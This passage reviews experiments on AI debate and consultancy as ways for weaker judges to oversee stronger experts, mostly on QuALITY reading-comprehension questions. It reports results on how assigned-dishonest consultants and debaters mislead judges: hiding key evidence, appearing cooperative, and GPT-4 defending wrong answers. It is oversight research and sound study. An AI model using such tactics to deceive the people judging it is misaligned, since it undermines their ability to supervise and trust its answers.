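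Barnes was less hopeful about debates on texts. She had tried some at OpenAI and concluded that they would not work robustly. When the question was whether a story implied something, debaters often didn't know which words had given them that impression, so they could not defend it. Evidence may also be spread across ten quotations that each prove little. The honest debater then has to estimate how much each one adds and persuade the judge that they don't all make the same point. But Barnes guessed that the NYU debates had failed simply because they were too short.

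### Adding counter-arguments

The group tested this explanation later that year. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to rebut individual arguments from the earlier dataset. The writers could add new snippets.

The researchers also tried to get more careful judges. They hired 32 freelancers, ran a pilot and kept the 16 who performed best. These judges gave one judgement after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. In the comparison condition, they had the story and snippets but no arguments.

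Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, it paid to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure of an answer. Judges turned out to be more confident than the researchers expected, and several said they disliked appearing indecisive. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to 75% and told the judges that abstaining was far better than answering incorrectly. After the counter-arguments, the results were:

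| Incentive to abstain | Material besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (60%) | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak (60%) | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong (75%) | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong (75%) | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under both incentives, judges gave slightly fewer correct answers with the arguments than without them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Under the strong incentive, the gap came entirely from abstentions. When judges chose an answer, they were right 83% of the time with or without the arguments.

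The counter-arguments made little difference. Under the strong incentive, the share of correct answers rose between the first and second judgements by 4.1 percentage points when judges read counter-arguments and by 3.4 points when they read no arguments. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from looking at the question again. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but these figures make a large one unlikely.

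Poorly written arguments do not explain the result either. The researchers read four of the stories and rated all the arguments about them from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could not think of a better one. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

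While rating the arguments, Parrish and colleagues noticed two kinds of question. For some, the story plainly supported one answer and the other was false, so the honest writer could argue from quotations while the dishonest writer had to lie or take facts out of context. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to these could be defensible, with one only better or more complete, so the two sides were more evenly matched. The researchers suspected that these interpretive questions made QuALITY especially difficult for debate. If so, the null result is partly due to the choice of questions rather than an advantage for liars.

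### Does the result count against debate?

Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, but left open the possibility that it might help with highly technical tasks. Even the conclusion about reading comprehension depends on how they set up the debates.

The judges could search the story, so they did not have to rely on the debaters, although debate is meant for questions that judges cannot check in this way. One question in the two-turn study concerns an alien ship that has captured some people. The dishonest writer claims that the ship's masters are probably bounty hunters, and the honest writer replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge can check this by searching the story for the phrase.

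Later experiments that hid the story had better results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and human judges who saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI expert who argued for an assigned answer, and 60% with no help. Some of the gain over 60% must come from seeing parts of the story, as it did with snippets in 2022. But the single expert could also quote the story, so quotations alone don't explain debate's ten-point advantage. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also found an advantage for debate with human debaters and a hidden story.

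Access to the story cannot be the whole explanation, because people can benefit from help even when they have the story. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer QuALITY questions with all four options. They averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% when they could chat with an AI assistant that had the story but often made mistakes. One successful strategy was to ask for a quotation and check it against the text. The figures come from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth who scored 89% without help. The assistant was also meant to be helpful, whereas half of the writers in the debate studies were defending wrong answers. Still, unlike the judges of the written arguments, the participants could ask for the evidence they needed.

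Being able to ask questions may matter less in a debate, where an opponent can ask them. The judges in Khan's standard debates read finished transcripts and still reached 88% accuracy. But those debaters had three rounds to answer each other, while the people who wrote the opening arguments in the NYU studies never had to defend them. A dishonest writer faced at most one reply, from someone who joined the project later, and could not weaken their case further by defending a bad claim. This is a weak version of the pressure that is meant to make lying difficult in the 2018 game. After the two-turn result, Bowman wrote that his group remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion.

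More rounds do not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with AI systems as both debaters and judges. The judge saw the whole problem, just as the NYU judges could read the whole story. One model, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the NYU writers, the critic could take the side it considered right.

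Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, compared with when the judge heard only the proposer. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The judges improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no measurable change.

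Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts from one failed pairing and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain when debate helps.

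Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in any pairing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Counter-arguments had also failed to help at NYU, but the first NYU arguments did not respond to each other, whereas the critic's opening statement responded to the proposer's solution. That makes it closer to an NYU counter-argument than to an opening argument, and it helped when the judge had good reason to check it and did so. The tasks also had answers that a program could verify, unlike the questions about a story's mood or meaning that troubled the NYU researchers.

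## Live debates with practised debaters, 2023

In the 2022 work, judges could search the story themselves, and no writer had to defend an argument for long. Michael and colleagues instead showed judges only what the debaters quoted from the story, and let them continue a debate for as long as they found it useful. Most of the debaters came from NYU's debate team.

### How the debates ran

The questions again came from QuALITY, and each debate again set the correct answer against a tempting wrong one. The researchers used only hard questions about science fiction stories, since nobody can answer these from general knowledge. They left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences. A debate went as follows:

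1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and gives each answer a probability.
2. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither sees the other's.
3. The judge updates the probabilities and can ask questions, demand evidence or explain what they find unconvincing. The debaters see all of this.
4. The judge either ends the debate or continues it. If it continues, the debaters reply one after the other and the judge takes another turn.

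Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Together, the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge received both replies at once, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have revealed who they were.

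In early pilots, the judge took no part until the end and the debaters agreed when to stop. They sometimes argued over the same points repeatedly, and nobody corrected the judge's basic misunderstandings. Honest debaters tended to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

For comparison, the researchers ran sessions with only one expert, a format they called consultancy. The judge questioned a consultant who argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge didn't know which. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats.

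The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. They were 12 undergraduates from the debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

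### The judge's score

Participants competed for the best average score. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at the start scores 0. One who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores −1. The logarithm encourages judges to report what they really believe, because it penalises a confident mistake heavily. The second term discourages judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

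For example, suppose a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure of an answer, meaning that such answers are right 80% of the time. If the judge stops now, the logarithm will contribute 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or about −0.72, on average. If the judge expects one more round to make them 90% sure of one answer or the other, the average becomes 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. The extra round adds about 0.25 bits (the unit of information for base-2 logarithms) and the penalty for it is only 0.05, so the judge should continue.

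A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. The score had no penalty for length, because a penalty would have let a debater who expected to lose do better by losing quickly.

### What the judges got right

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
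|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even an expert could reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%).

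In the other three conditions, judges would on average have scored better by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping there. They answered most questions correctly, but lost points for long sessions and for being too confident when they were wrong.

GPT-4 did about equally well in debate and consultancy. It was a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the correct one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of sessions.

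### Why judges went wrong

The researchers looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, and one verdict could have several causes.

In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning.

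Consultancy mostly failed for a different reason. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can supply it. Judges developed tactics for drawing it out, such as asking the consultant to extend a quotation or to quote from a part of the story that had not come up. Dishonest consultants learned to appear cooperative, or said that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

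Unlike OpenAI's team, the NYU researchers did not tell judges to assume that one side never lied. Judges still usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes hurt honest debaters, who could misread the story. At least one honest debater lied on purpose because they thought it would help them win.

Michael and colleagues inferred that greater skill should make debate more accurate and consultancy less so, because a better honest debater would miss less evidence and a better dishonest consultant would hide more of it. The results fit this pattern. When people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. Dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and the researchers acknowledged that those in the study might have missed strategies that would beat an honest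 opponent.

### Limits of the experiment

The participants were few and unusually well prepared. They learned the game from both sides and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Judging skill also varied widely. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. The 84% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well an average person would do.

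The conditions also started at different times. Human debates began in February, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. By then, the participants had months of experience with human debate and were still learning how to handle a lone consultant. The difference between the human formats remained barely significant (*p* = 0.049) after the researchers adjusted for which judges took part in each condition, but this adjustment cannot remove the effect of practice.

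Fiction suits debate because the whole truth is in one text, and a genuine quotation can expose a lie. Khan and colleagues noted that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that made their answer correct. Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, but their debates were short and about passages that the debaters could quote. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about subjects such as physics, where the problem first appeared.

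### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Consultancy may be too easy to beat, because the expert has to defend a wrong answer half of the time. In practice, a user would let an AI system choose its own answer. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed comparing debate with a version of consultancy in which the AI expert picks the answer and training rewards it according to how convincing the judge finds its case. If true answers are easier to defend, even an expert that wants to mislead the judge has to tell the truth to earn the reward.

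Roger argued that letting an expert choose which answer to argue for could even work better than debate. Suppose arguments for the correct answer are slightly more convincing on average, but the effect of any particular argument is hard to predict. The winner of a debate is then almost a matter of luck. An expert who chooses its own answer still has a reason to choose the correct one, because that always gives it a better chance of convincing the judge.

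In the discussion under the post, a researcher who had run the consultancy experiments agreed that nobody should use the 50/50 version to answer real questions. They had chosen it to measure how much the judge learns from each format. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a judge can be right 90% of the time by agreeing with everything it says, without supervising it. With an even split, a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. The researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the AI system also chooses its answer. Another commenter doubted that truth has an advantage when the judge hears only one side. An expert could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and a judge who knew little mathematics might accept it unless they also saw the case against it.

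*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open debate with open consultancy, using AI models as experts and judges. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, the expert chose the correct answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. On questions without a hidden text, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. But when the expert had chosen a wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in debate than in consultancy.

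Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task, but warned that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They therefore had the judges answer without help as a second baseline. Debate beat this baseline when the text was hidden, but gave little or no advantage on most other questions. The NYU result is therefore good evidence that an opponent helps when the judge has no reason to trust the expert, but it doesn't show that debate is better than other ways of using an expert who is usually right.

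### From human to AI debaters

No study published since 2023 appears to have used human debaters again, and Carro and colleagues name none in their October 2026 review of earlier work. Human debates are slow to run. The NYU experiment took almost a year from the first pilots to the final results. AI debaters also let researchers vary skill directly, which is the best way to test the prediction that skill helps debate and harms consultancy.

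Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive and less accurate as consultants did, as the NYU group had predicted. Michael told Quanta Magazine that models had become good enough at debating for results to start appearing. In Khan's trial with human judges, wrong verdicts after debates most often followed weak arguments from the honest debater, who had usually quoted the wrong passages. Honest debaters at NYU had often made a similar mistake.

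Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to win debates. The model first learned from transcripts that included the NYU human debates, then practised against itself in front of an AI judge. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debater improved. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge had no clear effect on accuracy, despite predictions of harm. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, whereas the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

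Arnesen and colleagues also tested why debate worked better. They showed the judge arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's case. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals. The 2023 experiment had no such condition, so it cannot show whether rebuttals mattered more when people wrote them.

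Kenton and colleagues found only a small benefit from stronger debaters, mainly on questions about hidden texts. Together, these experiments support the prediction that skill helps debate, at least when one side can quote a text the other cannot deny. The evidence that skill harms consultancy is less consistent.

Members of the NYU group also tried to replace the hidden story with a real difference in understanding. They asked people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. AI models argued for the answers, and the judges could search the web. In two small pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, the models could not defend wrong answers convincingly. One question concerned a function that counts sentences beginning with "I", which returns 0 for "Hello world". A consultant defending the answer 1 appealed to the function's "abstract"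 and "metaphorical" meaning, and the judge saw through it. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. The group dropped the project but did not count it against debate, because testing whether judges can resist deception requires models that can lie convincingly.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The NYU judges started with no opinion about the stories. In 91% of the sessions, their first probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. The 2018 proposal had also called for tests on subjects where people are biased. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) moved in this direction in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The judges said whether each claim was true, questioned either two AI debaters or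 one AI consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges. Consultants talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debates. Sceptical judges improved with both formats, and the 4.7-point gap between the formats in their final results was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

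This answers only part of the 2018 question, which was whether longer debates reduce a bias. The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so the sceptics' general views had little effect on how often they judged these claims correctly. Debate helped people who held firm opinions, but there was little bias to correct. Every debate had three rounds, so the experiment could not show whether length matters.

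Carro and colleagues came closer by writing questions where a false general belief makes the wrong answer attractive. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with research into them, when it actually restricted an existing market. Debate still made individual judges more accurate, and majority votes among several judges improved slightly more, from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate together brought no further improvement.
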